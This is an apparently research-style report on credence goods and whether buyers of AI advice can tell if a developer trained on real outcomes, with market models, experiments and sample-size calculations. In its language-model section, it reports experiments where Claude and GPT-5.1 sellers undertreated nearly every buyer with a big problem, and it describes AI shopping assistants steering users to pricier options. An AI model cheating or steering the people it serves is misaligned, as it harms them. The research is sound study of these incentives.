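# Credence goods and AI advice: can buyers see whether an AI was optimized for real outcomes?

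## Credence goods, slow feedback and three ways to train an AI adviser

A credence good is a good or service whose quality, or fit to the buyer's need, the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. A customer whose car works after a repair never finds out whether it needed the new part. Economists have studied such markets since the early 1970s, mostly because sellers who know more than their customers can cheat them.

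AI systems now do some of the work of these sellers. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about medicine, money and law that people used to take to a human expert. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites consumer reports in which between 62% and 74% of Gen Z and Millennial Americans use generative AI to manage their finances. (One of those reports comes from a company with an AI finance app to sell, so the true figures may be lower.)

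Some advice concerns decisions whose results take years to appear, such as whether to expand a business, how to save for old age or which policy a government should adopt. A developer could train an AI on how such advice eventually turned out, or on data that is quicker and cheaper to collect. Would customers notice the difference, and would a developer that trained on eventual outcomes win any business by doing so?

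### Search, experience and credence

The economist Phillip Nelson first distinguished between qualities a buyer can discover before buying and those revealed only by use in 1970. Nelson (1974) restated the distinction in *Advertising as Information* with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality because the customer can see it in the shop, while the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality because the customer has to buy a tin and eat it.

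The distinction determines what power the buyer has over the seller. A shop gains little by overselling a dress, because the customer sees it before paying and at most wastes a trip. She can judge tinned tuna only after buying it, so her main control is not to buy it again. Nelson thought this control was enough to keep sellers truthful about what a product is for, but not about how good it is. The maker of a stomach remedy has little reason to sell it as a foot balm, but has good reason to call it the most soothing remedy on the market, even if it is the least soothing.

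Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to the list, with repair services as a typical case. Schwarz (2020), in the lecture slides *Credence Goods*, quotes them as saying that someone who hires an expert "can evaluate only the results and not the procedure". Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a mechanic who changes brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the customer is content and comes back next year. Repeat purchases give the tuna canner a reason to maintain quality, but here they reward the mechanic for unnecessary work.

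Nelson classified the qualities of products, and a single product can have qualities of several kinds. A customer buying a tin of tuna can see the price on the shelf and judge the taste at dinner, but she can never learn from the tin's contents whether the fishermen spared the dolphins. Calling a whole product a credence good is shorthand for saying that the buyer can't check the quality she cares about most.

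### What exactly the buyer cannot see

Economists have used the term in two ways, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, take care to separate.

In the car-repair sense, the buyer sees the benefit but not whether the service was the one she needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, imagine a breakdown that calls only for an adjustment to the motor. A mechanic who replaces the entire engine also gets the car running, and the owner notices no difference except in the bill. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, similarly say that the customer can usually judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. The hidden excess can be large. Chiu and Karni cite a study of the Swiss canton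 of Ticino in which the general population had about a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did.

In the organic-food sense of a credence good, the buyer knows exactly what she wants, such as organically grown food, tuna caught without harm to dolphins or electricity from a low-emission plant. But she observes neither what she got nor its benefit. Dulleck and colleagues set this meaning aside and use the car-repair one, which is also the one in the formal model they build on.

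AI advice on slow matters is closer to organic food. Suppose a firm's owner asks an AI whether to build a second factory. She knows she wants profit, but she cannot tell whether the answer was right or what it was worth to her, either when she reads it or when she decides whether to pay for another year of the service. The car owner, by contrast, knows by evening whether the car starts. The comparison with organic food is imperfect, because the factory will eventually make or lose money, whereas a buyer of organic eggs may never learn whether they were organic. The firm's owner also resembles the car owner in one way, because she asked the AI without knowing which decision her firm needs.

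So results about car-repair markets apply to slow advice only with some care. Even in experiments where language models act as the experts, consumers find out whether the problem was fixed, as they do with car repairs. In Erlei's markets, a consumer earns 10 points if the treatment solves the problem and nothing if it fails. The factory owner has no such signal when her subscription comes up for renewal.

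A repair can be too small or too big, which economists call undertreatment and overtreatment, but bad advice can recommend the wrong kind of action, such as building a factory when the client should wait a year. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the word mistreatment for a service that does not fit the client, and they apply it to financial advice. In one study they review, auditors asked insurance agents in India about life insurance. The agents recommended a suitable product as rarely as 5% of the time, and commonly recommended products that raised their commissions instead. An AI adviser that earns no commission may still mistreat its users in this sense if its training never rewarded advice that fit them.

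Whether AI is a credence good depends on the task. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, separates the qualities of an AI service by how well users can observe them. Users can usually observe the price, interface and speed, but they often observe reliability and the later cost of errors only imperfectly, even after use. If someone asks an AI to fix a program that crashes, she can run it again to see whether the fix worked. The AI is then an experience good, and a bad one soon loses its customer. When she asks the same AI her question about the factory, she is buying a credence good.

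Dulleck and colleagues list the provision of software among their prime examples of credence goods. A fix that stops a crash may leave a security hole or add twice the code the job required, and a beginner would not notice, though an experienced programmer would. Similarly, Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with a medical education might be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, so the problem may disappear for her. Whether something is a credence good therefore depends on the buyer as well as on what she buys.

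Expertise helps much less with the factory. A seasoned executive may catch a sloppy argument or a wrong figure in the AI's answer, but she cannot look up whether demand will hold for the next three years.

### Why slow results teach so little

In this report, a slow-feedback field is one in which the result of a decision arrives late, depends partly on luck, and does not show what would have happened under the alternative. A buyer who overcomes one of these obstacles still faces the others.

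Delay is the plainest problem. In the Live Science article *AI is giving people bad money advice*, a finance professor puts financial advice in the same class as a mechanic's diagnosis and observes that clients often cannot tell whether it was good, sometimes for years. Meanwhile, they keep making decisions, including whether to keep the adviser. If delay were the only problem, buyers would eventually learn whether the advice was good.

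Even once the outcome is known, luck makes it weak evidence of how good the advice was. Emons gives the example of a wisdom tooth that hurts although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, Darby and Karni's original analysis already treated success as partly a matter of chance. Suppose the factory owner thinks it equally likely that her adviser is right 60% of the time or only 50% of the time. After three years of waiting, one correct answer shifts the odds to 6 to 5 in favor of the better adviser, which raises the probability from 50% to about 54.5%.

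Buyers also cannot see the counterfactual, the result of the choice nobody made. The owner of the car with the new engine cannot tell whether an adjustment would have been enough, because no identical car got the adjustment. The factory may earn a respectable profit even though the same money put into the firm's existing plant would have earned twice as much. If the AI advised against building, there is no factory to observe. Waiting longer does not help. More cases reduce the effect of luck, but without comparisons the owner still cannot tell what she gave up.

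These obstacles also affect the seller, since a developer that wants to train on real results has to wait for them. But a developer with thousands of business customers could, at least in principle, pool their results and average out much of the luck, while each customer sees only her own few results.

### Three things to train on

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for the research organization Ought, describe a spectrum of ways developers can supervise a machine-learning system. At one end, developers supervise outcomes. The system tries things, a signal measures how well they worked, and training adjusts the system's internals to raise that signal, whatever form they take. Their example is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. MuZero has separate parts for representing a position, predicting what follows and choosing a move,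 but training tunes them all together for reward, so none of them has to correspond to anything a person would recognize as a reason.

At the other end, the developer supervises the process and judges work by whether it is the right thing to do given what is known beforehand. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and modules well, not because they had seen many such telescopes deployed. For an AI, this means splitting a long task into short steps that make sense on their own and collecting human demonstrations or feedback on each step. Stuhlmüller and Byun sketch how this might work for the question of whether to take iron supplements. The AI would clarify what benefit the person hopes for, search for papers, check whether each one addresses the question and is a randomized trial or a review of such trials, discard the weak ones and summarize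 the rest. People could judge each step without waiting to see how the person's health turns out.

One of their cases is a "business decision advisor", which is nearly the same as the factory owner's AI. The outcome-based version learns about trades, product launches and hiring from business returns or other long-term measures, and so comes to favor actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for checking them thoroughly. In a mixture of the two, the system proposes several actions that look about equally good in advance, and a separate predictor of long-term results picks among them. They expect most real systems to fall between the two versions. For long-range planning and policy, they think gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", so the developer faces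 slow feedback too.

Outcome-optimized AI is trained on how its advice eventually turned out. Process-supervised AI is trained on whether evaluators approve its reasoning or proposed steps, without using the later results. Both definitions describe pure cases.

A market also offers a quicker signal than either, because customers rate answers, buy, and renew or cancel. Approval-optimized AI is AI trained or selected on these immediate reactions. Technically, it also learns from outcomes, since a rating is a measured result that training can raise, and Stuhlmüller and Byun classify a search engine tuned to its users' ratings as an outcome-based system. But a rating arrives within minutes and measures how the user felt about the answer, while the return on the factory is known only after three years. A developer that trains only on ratings can therefore truthfully say that it trains on outcomes.

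People can react favorably to advice without noticing that it gave them a worse deal. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes AI shopping assistants that steered people toward higher-priced options without improving quality. Users did not detect the steering or mark the AI down for it, and overall they found the advice helpful. This case involves steering rather than training on user ratings, so it does not establish what such training does to an adviser.

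Approval-optimized and process-supervised AI are easy to confuse because both depend on somebody's approval before the results are known. In process supervision, an evaluator with time and tools checks the reasoning step by step. In approval optimization, the user reacts to the answer as a whole, perhaps in a hurry, and may reward confidence or agreement with the plan she already had. If the evaluators are careless, the difference shrinks, and a process-supervised system ends up pleasing evaluators instead of customers.

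### The owner and her three advisers

The same example is used throughout, with invented numbers. Once a year, a firm's owner asks an AI whether to make a large investment. Three years later, she learns whether it paid off. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she also learns whether an investment she turned down would have paid off, though most owners never find this out. She can choose among three AI systems.

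| System | What its developer trains it on | When that signal arrives | Share of answers that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-optimized | How earlier advice turned out | After three years | 60% |
| Process-supervised | Evaluators' approval of its reasoning | Before anyone acts on it | 55% |
| Approval-optimized | Users' ratings, purchases and renewals | Within minutes, or at the next renewal | 50% |

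The approval-optimized system gets the best ratings. If good and bad investments are equally common, it is also no better than a coin.

The ranking by accuracy and the figures are both assumptions. An AI trained on a few hundred noisy results from three years ago could easily do worse than one whose reasoning careful evaluators had checked, and an AI that pleases its users might also be good. The example assumes that training on real results works, and works best, because otherwise there would be no puzzle about whether the market pays for it.

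Over ten years of annual decisions, the outcome-optimized system would give the owner six right answers on average, and the approval-optimized one would give her five. For large investments, one extra right answer in ten could be worth a great deal of money. But she will have asked for advice three times before the first result comes in. Until then, she can judge the systems only by their answers and by other users' ratings, which favor the one that is right least often of the three.

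## What competition, liability and reputation do in markets for credence goods

Long before anyone sold AI advice, car owners and patients had to choose among experts they could not judge. Economists have worked out in some detail how competition affects such buyers, mostly using a simple model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer published in 2006. In this model, sellers know exactly what each customer needs and may lie about it.

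### Two problems and two treatments

A buyer in this model has either a small problem or a big one. She cannot tell which, but the seller can. He offers a cheap treatment, which solves only the small problem, and an expensive one, which solves either.

A seller can undertreat a buyer with a big problem, overtreat one with a small problem, or overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labor, while overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note, however, that customers who fear overcharging may put off repairs.

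In Erlei's numerical example, half of all buyers have a big problem. Solving a problem of either size is worth 10 points to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Each seller posts a price in whole points for each treatment, and buyers compare prices before choosing a seller. A buyer who doesn't choose a seller gets 1.6 points.

If every buyer got the treatment she needed, the average treatment would cost 4, and buyer and seller would have 6 points to share.

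Now suppose that no rule restrains the seller. Once the buyer has committed herself, he earns most by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one, whatever her problem is. Buyers can work this out too. At a price of p, a buyer with a small problem keeps 10 − p, and a buyer with a big problem simply loses p. Since she doesn't know which she has, her expected gain is

½(10 − p) + ½(−p) = 5 − p.

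The buyer does better by staying away unless her average gain is at least 1.6, so the highest whole-number price she accepts is 3. Competing sellers all charge 3, since a price of 2 would only cover their costs. The buyer then gains 2 points on average and the seller gains 1. Half of the 6 points are lost because every buyer with a big problem pays for a treatment that does nothing for her.

An honest seller cannot solve this problem just by offering a better deal. He could charge 5 and always give the right treatment, which would leave the buyer 5 points and still earn him 1. But when a buyer has a big problem, switching to the cheap treatment would save him 4 points, and she cannot know that he won't. If she expects the switch, his offer is worth 5 − 5 = 0 to her, and she goes to a seller who charges 3. Competition therefore affects the price, which she can see, but does not improve the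 treatment.

### Two rules that should restore honesty

Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem, so he can't give the cheap treatment for a big problem. He has no reason to give the expensive treatment for a small problem, because he can bill for it without providing it. Buyers know they will be charged for the expensive treatment either way, so they choose the seller who posts the lowest price for it. The right treatment costs the seller 4 on average, and competition drives the price down to 5. Every bill for a small problem is false, but this does little harm because buyers expected it when they compared prices.

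Under verifiability, the buyer can check which treatment she got, but not whether she needed it, so the seller can bill only for the treatment he provided. He then prefers whichever treatment has the larger margin. If he charges 3 points for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, he makes 1 point on either and gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. His customers pay 5 on average and are left with 5. A seller who gave everyone the expensive treatment could not profitably charge less than 7, which would leave the buyer only 3. A buyer who understands margins therefore picks the seller whose margins are equal.

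| Rule | Price of cheap / expensive treatment | What the seller does | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any / 3 | Always gives the cheap treatment, bills for the expensive one | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Liability | any / 5 | Gives the right treatment, always bills for the expensive one | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Verifiability | 3 / 7 | Gives the right treatment and bills for it | 5 | 1 | 6 |

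In theory the two rules work equally well, but verifiability depends on much more from buyers and sellers. It works only if the buyer knows the seller's costs and can work out the seller's margins from them, and if the seller tells the truth when there is nothing to gain by lying.

Both results also need assumptions that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer list. Buyers must all face the same risk of a big problem and value its solution equally. The seller must provide a treatment at the price he posted, even at a loss, and the buyer must accept the treatment he recommends. Fong and colleagues (2014), whose work they review, let the buyer refuse and found that verifiability then no longer guarantees honesty. If one of the problems is both much more common and more worthwhile to solve, the seller does best by treating everybody as if they had that one. A firm's owner can always ignore her AI's advice,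 so the assumption that the buyer must accept the recommendation fails for her too.

The assumption that matters most for advice is easier to overlook. Diagnosis in the model costs nothing and is always right.

### What 936 students did

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 undergraduates. They formed groups of eight, with four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 16 rounds with the values and costs given above. (Sellers who did not trade also got 1.6 points, unlike in Erlei's version.)

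The researchers switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on or off, giving 16 combinations. With competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose one. Without it, the computer paired each buyer with a seller at random. With reputation, a buyer could recognize a seller she had met before, but she didn't know how he had treated other buyers. After every round, buyers saw what they had earned and could work out from that whether the treatment had solved their problem.

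Efficiency in the table is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved. The figures in brackets are rates of undertreatment among buyers with a big problem. Liability rules out undertreatment.

| Rule | No competition or reputation | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% (53%) | 27% (56%) | 13% (73%) | 14% (64%) |
| Verifiability | 16% (60%) | 30% (38%) | 34% (53%) | 46% (36%) |
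| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability had by far the largest effect, raising efficiency from 18% to 84%. Efficiency was only 16% with verifiability, which should have worked just as well as liability. In the two markets without liability, competition or reputation, buyers earned about 1 point a round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

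Competition cut prices by about 2 points on average, which brought in more buyers. With neither rule in force, buyers traded 73% of the time under competition, compared with 45% without it. But sellers undertreated them at least as often, and efficiency did not rise.

Dulleck and colleagues conclude that competition does not help without liability, which is slightly too strong. When buyers could verify the treatment, competition raised efficiency from 16% to 34%, a statistically significant difference. Even so, more than half of the buyers with big problems in that market got the useless treatment. Competition seems to help somewhat when buyers can judge sellers by something besides price.

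Verifiability did little by itself because sellers rarely posted the equal margins that were supposed to keep them honest. Only about 4% of their price pairs had equal margins. The most common pair was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. Those prices would have split the gains evenly if everyone had been honest, but they gave the seller 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one.

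Equal margins did not always work either. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 points whichever treatment he gives. For a small problem, the buyer keeps 6 points if he correctly gives the cheap treatment and 2 if he gives the expensive one. A seller who dislikes ending up with less than the buyer can therefore make their payoffs equal by overtreating her, without earning any less himself. Sellers with equal margins overtreated about 40% of the time, and the researchers think a dislike of unequal payoffs explains it.

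The weak effect of reputation is more relevant to AI advice. Buyers reacted to cheating when they noticed it. In the markets without liability, competition or reputation, they traded in the next round 57% of the time after a treatment that worked and 32% after being undertreated. But even the cheap treatment solves a small problem, so if a seller gave it to everybody, the half of his customers with small problems noticed nothing wrong.

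Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2007, 2008) ran essentially the same game, except that all their buyers needed the high quality. Buyers could therefore see every act of cheating, which made the good an experience good, like Nelson's tinned tuna. Reputation and competition both had large effects. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation had less effect in their own experiment because cheating could stay hidden. Their buyers saw every failed treatment, but those with small problems could not tell when a seller cheated. If Dulleck and colleagues are right, that was enough to make reputation much less effective. The owner who asks about her factory has to renew for the first time before she sees even the failures.

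Reputation may even have made buyers too trusting. With no rules and no competition, it raised trade from 45% to 63%, while undertreatment stayed about the same. Only sellers earned significantly more as a result.

In the market with no safeguards, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round, though they could have earned more by cheating. The standard model does not account for such honest sellers, and their presence is one reason the market did not collapse as predicted.

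### Dentists, taxi drivers and repair shops

Students playing for about 14 euros may not behave like professionals, but researchers have also tested real experts. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (28%) recommended treatment anyway, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer.

The same review covers experiments with taxi rides and computer repairs. Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) found that about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged. In a later study in Athens, 37% of passengers who mentioned that their employer would pay for the ride faced an inflated bill, against 20% of those who did not. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers to Austrian repair shops. The average bill was about 70 euros, and it rose by more than 80% when the customer said that an insurer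 would cover it. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and from hours that nobody had worked.

These experts have plenty of competitors, so competition alone does not keep them honest. The experiments also show that their honesty depends a lot on whether the customer cares about the bill. When a customer mentions insurance to a repair shop, the computer needs the same repair, but the shop learns that the customer has less reason to complain.

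In another field experiment, by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) and summarized by Erlei, online ratings improved outcomes for customers, but diagnosing the problem themselves beforehand did not. Ratings combine the experiences of many customers, whereas each student in the laboratory had only her own. Ratings probably also helped because customers can report within a day of a computer repair whether the computer works and what they paid. A factory owner who rates advice about her factory after a day can report only whether she liked it, and even a thousand such ratings would not show whether the advice worked.

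### Language models as sellers

Erlei repeated the game with people and language models in different roles. Everyone played only once under each rule, so sellers had no reputation to protect. The model was Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later models may behave differently.

When people sold to people with no rules in force, about two-thirds of the buyers went to a seller, and about 30% of the sellers planned to cheat at least one customer. Erlei then had Claude play for the sellers, with instructions to maximize their earnings. It planned to undertreat every buyer with a big problem. Only 44% to 50% of the buyers came, and efficiency fell from 61% to 37% or 38%. (Erlei's measure of efficiency counts what buyers get by staying away, so these figures don't compare with the students'.)

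A group of sellers still earned more with Claude, between 5.2 and 10 points depending on what data Claude had seen, than the 3.2 points human sellers earned on their own. A seller who considered only his own income would therefore have used Claude, even though it made the market as a whole worse off. Under liability, the efficiency loss disappeared because Claude had to solve the buyer's problem and buyers knew this.

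Under verifiability, Erlei gave one version of Claude the prices and choices from 300 rounds of trading among people. Claude then charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, so its margin was the same on both, and it attracted as many buyers as human sellers did. It gave every buyer the cheap treatment, even though it would have earned just as much by giving each buyer the treatment they needed. Equal margins reassure buyers about a human seller, but they were not a reliable sign of how this version of Claude would treat its buyers.

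In simulations where Claude played both buyers and sellers, the sellers' honesty depended heavily on their instructions. Sellers with no stated aim tended to cheat, while those told to care about fairness or about the total earnings of both sides were mostly honest. Without liability, these instructions did no good, because buyers could not see them and never approached a seller.

So Erlei let human buyers see the AIs' aims. Human sellers could hand their decisions over to Claude and choose its aim, and most did. The two most popular aims were to maximize the seller's own earnings and to maximize the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When the aims were hidden and no other rule was in force, 53% of buyers went to an AI that maximized the seller's earnings, probably because it charged less, and 20% went to one that maximized combined earnings. When Erlei disclosed the aims, these shares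 changed to 11% and 58%, and efficiency rose from 52% to 74%. Liability still had a larger effect, but disclosure achieved a good part of that effect without anybody having to prove that a treatment had failed.

Disclosure worked in this experiment because the software really did give Claude the aim that the buyer read about. In an ordinary market, a selfish seller could advertise a generous AI, and Erlei expects buyers to dismiss such claims unless regulation backs them. The experiment therefore shows what credible disclosure could achieve, but leaves open who would make it credible.

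The simulations also don't settle what happens when AI buyers gain experience. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for all the buyers and sellers and let some groups trade for 16 rounds. In single-round games without any rules, buyers avoided every kind of seller except those instructed to maximize joint earnings. Those sellers attracted customers by charging so little that they lost money.

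When the AI market ran over repeated rounds, self-interested sellers competed fiercely on price. They cut their prices over the first few rounds, and from the fourth round almost every buyer traded. But the sellers still planned to undertreat nearly everyone with a big problem, and buyers kept coming back. Buyers looked at how low the prices were and gave little thought to the incentives those prices created for sellers. A seller who had any customers typically served about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two in the experiment with students.

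Letting buyers recognize sellers made GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated aim somewhat more honest, and their rate of undertreatment fell from nearly 100% to 87%. When sellers were self-interested, buyers who could recognize them earned much less over 16 rounds than buyers who couldn't, but this gap may be due more to which buyers happened to have big problems than to anything the sellers did. The self-interested sellers undertreated every buyer with a big problem whether or not buyers could recognize them, and average prices differed by less than 0.2 points.

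Erlei and Meub found the largest differences when they changed the sellers' aim. In the repeated markets without rules, sellers instructed to care about fairness or joint earnings undertreated at most a few percent of buyers. Sellers who maximized joint earnings still lost money in those markets, so a business probably wouldn't choose that aim unless buyers could see it and would pay for it.

### Sincere sellers who are wrong

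Remedies that depend on buyers punishing bad sellers did little for the students, even though they learned after every round whether their problem was solved. These remedies would probably do even less for an owner who waits three years to find out.

These experiments also differ from AI advice in that all the sellers know the right answer, so the only question is whether they will act on it. An AI adviser may be worse than its rival even if it was not built to cheat anyone. The three systems that the owner can choose from are right 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, and they can differ in this way without any of them lying to her. Erlei's disclosure of aims would not help her much, because all three developers could truthfully say that they want her firm to prosper.

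An AI that sells only advice also lacks the mechanic's most obvious motive to recommend unnecessary repairs, because it doesn't sell repairs. A laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2017), which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, tested a similar arrangement in which one expert diagnoses and another treats. Separating the roles removed the diagnosing expert's motive to oversell but added no motive to diagnose correctly. Overtreatment fell by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%, so efficiency hardly changed.

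In this literature, costly diagnosis is the closest parallel to training an AI on outcomes. An expert can spend time and money finding out what the customer needs, or he can guess, and she cannot tell which he did. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe Bester and Dahm (2018), who ask what contract would make the expert do the diagnosis. In their model, the customer pays a fixed price, and if the cheap treatment fails, the expert has to provide the expensive one for free in the next period. She has no reason to lie about the result, and he bears the cost of his mistakes, so he diagnoses carefully.

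This solution depends on the customer not minding the wait. If she does, she bears part of the harm from a wrong diagnosis herself, and the contract no longer gives the expert enough reason to do the work. Bester and Dahm's remedy is to split diagnosis and treatment between two experts. If the customer reports a failure, the diagnosing expert earns less and the treating expert earns that much more, so her total bill stays the same and she still has no reason to lie. An AI adviser is already separate from the builders of the factory, but its fee would have to depend on a result that arrives three years later, and the owner would have to be able to tell a failure from a success.

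### Liability when failure comes late

Liability was the most effective remedy in nearly all of these experiments, and in principle it could reward developers for training AI on outcomes even if no buyer could recognize such an AI. Suppose each wrong answer costs the owner $1 million and the developer must compensate her. The outcome-optimized system is wrong 40% of the time, so its developer expects to pay $400,000 per decision, while the developer of the approval-optimized system expects to pay $500,000. The developer of the better system could then charge up to $100,000 less, and the owner would only have to compare prices.

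The same arithmetic shows why no chatbot subscription comes with such a contract. Even the best of the three developers would have to charge more than $400,000 per decision to stay in business. Most of that would cover losses from bad luck that no adviser could have foreseen, so the owner would in effect be buying mainly insurance on her factory.

She would also have less reason to run the factory well. Dulleck and colleagues give this as one reason why strict liability, under which the seller pays for a failure whether or not he was at fault, is hard to impose even on doctors. The result often depends on the customer's actions as well as the seller's. Their other reason is that a court has to be able to establish the result, and a patient may know she is still in pain but be unable to prove it. The factory's accounts would not establish the result either, since they don't show what the alternative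 would have brought.

Delay makes things worse. A developer that sells advice today would owe no compensation for three years. A careful company would save for those claims. A company that expected to be bankrupt by then, or didn't think that far ahead, could save nothing and charge less, and its customers would find out only when they tried to claim.

Liability can also distort advice. Dulleck and colleagues point out that sellers have a reason to overtreat if diagnosis is imperfect and customers can sue for insufficient treatment. Suppose, using the model's numbers, that a seller's diagnosis is right only half the time and he must pay the buyer 10 points whenever a treatment fails. If he follows his diagnosis, he spends an average of 4 points on treatment and 2.5 on compensation, because a quarter of his customers have a big problem but get the cheap treatment. If he gives everyone the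 expensive treatment, he spends only 6. When the diagnosis is right 60% of the time, following it also costs him 6 on average, so he still gains nothing by using it.

An AI adviser liable for bad outcomes could probably avoid blame by advising against every factory, much as a mechanic could by replacing every engine. A factory that was never built cannot visibly fail, and the owner would have trouble showing that she lost anything by not building it. Courts can avoid punishing bad luck by asking whether the adviser took proper care, regardless of the result. But a developer liable only for carelessness has much more reason to make its AI's reasoning defensible than to train the AI on how its advice turned out.

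## The argument that buyers put little pressure on sellers to optimize for outcomes

A developer that trains its AI on how the AI's advice turned out pays for that training whether or not customers notice a difference. It recovers the money only if there is competitive pressure, meaning that a seller who makes this improvement gains customers or can charge more, and a seller who doesn't make it loses business to rivals who do. When buyers can't judge quality, dishonest sellers can cheat them, and honest sellers may have no reason to improve.

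The argument that this pressure is weak has five premises:

1. Outcome-optimized AI would give better advice than AI trained in other ways.
2. Buyers cannot learn this from their own results.
3. They cannot see it in the advice.
4. No one tells them credibly.
5. Sellers invest only in what buyers reward.

If all five are true, competition does little to make sellers train AI on outcomes.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 rule out the ways a buyer could discover which AI is better: her own experience, the answers themselves and somebody else's word. The argument depends on all three premises, because one reliable way would be enough for sellers to profit from better advice. How much a buyer can learn from experience can largely be calculated. We need evidence about users and institutions to judge whether she can recognize good advice by reading it and whether anyone can credibly vouch for it.

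Premise 1 is needed to show that weak pressure does harm. If training on outcomes did not improve advice, buyers would have nothing to reward, so the pressure would still be weak, but nobody would be worse off for it.

### Sellers are short of results too

The example of the owner and her three advisers assumes premise 1. In practice, a developer would have to persuade its customers to report what they did and how it went, and it could not use the results of advice given in 2026 to improve a product before 2029.

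A developer could save time by using old decisions, such as companies' decisions ten years ago about whether to build a factory. But the AI may already have read how those companies fared, and there are no records of what the unbuilt factories would have earned.

So premise 1 is plausible mainly where results are plentiful. If no company sells an outcome-optimized adviser on thirty-year pension plans, that may be because there are too few results to train one. In that case, buyers' ignorance would not be the cause, and informing them would not solve the problem.

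### How many decisions it takes to tell two advisers apart

Suppose the outcome-optimized system is right 60% of the time and the process-supervised one is right 55% of the time. To check whether the first is better, the owner gives each system its own set of comparable investment decisions and counts the right answers.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). By those standards, the number of decisions she needs for each system is

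(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

The first bracket comes from the two standards of proof, the second measures how much luck affects the counts, and 0.05 is the gap in accuracy. If she made one decision a year with each system, she would need more than 1,500 years.

She could do better by asking both systems every question. Suppose they disagree on 15% of questions and she always learns the right answer. For the better system to be five points more accurate overall, it must be right and the other wrong on 10% of all questions, and the reverse on 5%, so it is right in two out of three disagreements. She needs about 70 disagreements to be reasonably sure of that, which takes about 470 questions. She needs fewer questions this way because the systems agree so often. If they made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about half the questions, and she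 would again need around 1,500.

Larger gaps are much easier to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 385 decisions per system, while telling 80% from 50% takes about 36. Even 36 decisions would take the owner most of a career, but a company that made ten a year with each system would need less than four years, plus the wait for the last results. A buyer of that size could therefore learn from experience that an adviser was really bad.

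Some buyers can also detect small gaps. A bank that decides on 3,100 business loans a year could send half of them to each system and have its 1,530 results per system when the loans fall due. It would not see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, unless it lent to some of them. Premise 2 is therefore false for buyers who make many similar decisions and keep records. It holds for most people and most firms, and for decisions that even large organizations make rarely, such as whether to enter a new country.

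### Acting on a hint

Buyers don't run significance tests before changing suppliers, so these numbers may seem irrelevant. The owner has to use some adviser next year, and she should pick the one that looks better so far, even if the evidence is weak.

Suppose the buyer has ten results from each system, picks the system with more right answers and tosses a coin if they tie. She picks the better system about 59% of the time, because it scores higher in about half of all cases, lower in about a third and the same in the rest. If both systems answer the same ten questions and disagree on 15% of them, the figure rises to about 65%.

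This does not help her much. If a wrong answer costs $1 million, the better system saves her $50,000 per decision on average. Picking it 59% of the time rather than 50% is worth only about $4,500 per decision.

The sellers have more at stake. If every owner chose this way, the better seller would have 59 customers for every 41 its rival had, or 44% more. That is a large reward for five points of accuracy, so buyers can put pressure on sellers without being sure which one is better.

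But the owner would need years to get the hint. If she made two large decisions a year and gave one to each system, she would wait twelve years for ten results from each, and she would have to pay for both systems until the last decision. After three years, when she has one result from each, the split among such owners would be only 52.5 to 47.5. The gap would probably be even smaller among real buyers, because most will never try two advisers side by side.

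Szech (2011), in *Becoming a bad doctor*, models a market in which patients ask one former patient of each doctor whether the treatment worked. If it did, they believe that doctor will certainly cure them too, and they go to the cheapest doctor with a good report. Szech lists financial advice and business consulting among the markets that might work this way.

Better doctors attract more patients in this model, but the difference in patients is smaller than the difference in success rates. If one seller's advice works 60% of the time and another's works 55%, the better seller earns about 9% more and has less than 9% more customers.

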